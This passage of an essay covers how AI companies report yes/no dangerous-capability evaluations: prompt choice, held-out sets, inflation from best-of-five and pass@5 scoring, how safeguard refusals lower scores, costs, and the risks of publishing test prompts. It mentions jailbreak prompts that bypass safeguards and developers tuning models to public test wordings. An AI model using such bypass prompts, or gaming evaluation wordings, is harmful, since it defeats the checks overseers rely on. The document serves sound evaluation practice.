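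Companies must also report uncertainty and the results of major changes to the test conditions, or state that they didn't test any. Another invented example shows why changes in wording belong in such a report. A model averages 47.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points between runs, but scores 68.8% in a run with a more "academic" framing. The paper gives ten runs as the basis for the average. If the runs differed only by chance, the best of ten would score about:

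47.3 + 1.54 × 8.2 ≈ 60%

The academic framing may have helped, but one run is weak evidence. More runs with it would show whether the evaluators had found a better prompt or had just been lucky.

McCaslin and colleagues also want companies to state which scores would count as strong evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and whether they chose them before the test. In their example, a score below 60% on multiple-choice questions, the level of science undergraduates, would "clearly indicate" that the capability is absent. A low score supports that conclusion only if the evaluators used a good prompt. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, scored at chance on Villuri and colleagues' logic test only because its threshold between yes and no was badly placed.

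The standard has gaps that matter for yes/no tests. None of its criteria specifically requires evaluators to report how many prompts they tried, the result for each prompt, the balance of the classes, or separate hit and false-alarm rates. It also doesn't require a held-out set. In one model answer, the evaluators develop their prompts on "a representative subset of items" without stating whether those items also count towards the final score.

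The same model answer describes a method that would be disastrous on yes/no questions. The evaluators generate five replies to each question and keep the one with the highest score. With only two possible answers, a model that guesses at random would get at least one reply right on nearly every question:

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

This method can make sense when a user could recognise a successful reply, such as a program that has to pass a test. On a yes/no question, the user doesn't know which of the five replies is right. Evaluators who use several replies should combine them by a rule that doesn't depend on the answer key, such as a majority vote.

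### What companies report

Companies usually publish their test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues noted that these reports often left out basic details of the method. They also described how OpenAI, when testing its o3 model, replaced the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a published test about laboratory procedures, with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. A score on one version is a poor guide to performance on the other, so readers need to know about the change.

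The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies' elicitation practices with the EU Code, covering models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It lists practices such as flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and "pass@5" results in weapons-related tests. Pass@5 counts a question as passed if any of five attempts succeeds, so guessing can inflate scores on yes/no questions, as it can when only the best of five replies is kept.

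*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to three reports published in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. All these comparisons cover older models, so they don't show what companies now disclose about their prompts.

Some features of the autumn 2026 system cards help readers interpret scores. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests OpenAI used to assess high and critical levels of biological capability from "additional informational assessments". This matches STREAM's criterion that readers should be able to tell which results matter most to the safety assessment.

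OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for static jailbreaks, which are fixed prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, and for attacks that take several turns. Companies could likewise report separate capability scores for direct questions, reframed questions and prompts that require written steps.

Readers also need to know which version of a model the evaluators tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of the same model. Fable has additional safeguards that block certain high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks.

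Safeguards can affect a yes/no score. Suppose a model without safeguards has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Safeguards then block 40% of the replies in each class, and the scorer counts every refusal as No.

| Configuration | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| With safeguards, refusals counted as No | 48% | 12% | 68% |

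The model's ability to tell the cases apart hasn't changed. Reporting the number of refusals, as STREAM recommends, would help explain the lower score. However, a version without safeguards doesn't always do better. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that scored higher with safeguards on two tests, and suggest that the training to remove refusals may have reduced its performance.

### A short reporting list

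The table lists what a reader needs to know to interpret a yes/no result and applies each item to the hypothetical test of whether a model can spot security flaws in code.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact prompts | The full text of every prompt, with the scoring rule |
| Number tried | 12: four direct questions, four reframed questions and four prompts with written steps |
| How the evaluators chose one | Highest balanced accuracy on 200 development snippets (84%) |
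| Class balance | 200 flawed and 200 sound snippets in the held-out set |
| Hit and false-alarm rates | 82% and 24% with the chosen prompt, 12% and 4% with the plain direct question |
| AUC, where probabilities are available | 0.66 with the plain direct question |
| Spread across variants | Balanced accuracy from 54% to 80% on the held-out set |
| Held-out result | Balanced accuracy of 79% with the chosen prompt (95% interval: 75% to 83%) |

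The chosen prompt is the open-ended question "What could an attacker do with this code, if anything?", so there are no Yes and No probabilities from which to calculate an AUC. Another prompt scored 80% on the held-out snippets, compared with 79% for the chosen prompt. The evaluators should still report 79% as their main result, because switching now would mean using the held-out set to choose the prompt.

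A misleading summary of this test would be:

> The model cannot recognise security flaws. Its accuracy was 54%, close to chance.

An accurate one would be:

> We chose the best of 12 prompts using separate data. On 400 new snippets, half of them flawed, the model flagged 82% of the flawed snippets and 24% of the sound ones. Balanced accuracy was 79% with this prompt and ranged from 54% to 80% across all 12.

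The misleading version treats failure under one wording as a lack of ability. The model rarely answered Yes to the direct question, so its hit and false-alarm rates were both low. A better threshold would explain only part of the improvement, because under the simple signal detection model, an AUC of 0.66 allows an accuracy of at most about 61%. The chosen prompt probably also helped the model tell flawed code from sound code.

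Separate error rates also let readers estimate how the model would perform where flaws are more or less common than in the test set. Suppose a software company uses the chosen prompt on code in which only 2% of snippets have a flaw. Out of 10,000 snippets, the model would correctly flag 164 of the 200 flawed ones and wrongly flag 2,352 of the 9,800 sound ones. Only about one in 15 flagged snippets would have a flaw. The company could not have worked this out from the balanced accuracy alone.

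### The cost of testing many prompts

For yes/no questions, the computing cost of trying several prompts is usually small. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Running 12 prompts on 400 snippets takes 4,800 calls to the model. With 500 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per call, the cost is:

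input: 4,800 × 500 × $8 / 1,000,000 ≈ $19

output: 4,800 × 2,000 × $40 / 1,000,000 = $384

Ten runs of every prompt would cost about $4,000. For long tasks in which the model works as an agent, a single run of the 12 prompts would cost $192,000 if each attempt used a million output tokens. Evaluators could then test most prompts on a small sample, or use a method such as PromptEval to estimate the missing results.

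Staff time may matter more than computing costs. In STREAM's invented example of good reporting, six full-time researchers spend eight weeks on elicitation. Few organisations could do this for every test, but even a small team can try a few different kinds of question and report how many it tried. Evaluators should also put in more effort when a mistake can't be undone, as when a company publishes a model's weights, than when it can be corrected later, as when a bakery sorts its messages badly.

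### Publishing the test prompts

Publishing test prompts can make a test less useful or help people misuse a model. If the test items appear online, later models may learn the answers during training. Some items also contain dangerous information, such as details of how to modify a pathogen. Publishing only the template around the items is usually less risky. For example, an evaluator can publish "Does this code contain a security flaw? Answer Yes or No" without revealing any of the code.

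However, publishing a template lets a developer train a model to do well with that exact wording. To detect this, evaluators can keep a few equivalent templates private and compare the scores. If a new model does much better with the public wordings than with the private ones, and older models don't, the developer may have trained it on the public wordings.

Some prompts are dangerous to publish, for example because they bypass a model's safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues would let a company withhold these if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body confirms in the report that it has received them. If elicitation methods are too sensitive to publish, they want the independent body to confirm that the work was rigorous. On a yes/no test, that should include checking how the company chose its prompt and whether it kept the held-out items separate.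 The company can still publish the number of prompts, the class balance, the error rates and the spread of scores without revealing the wording.
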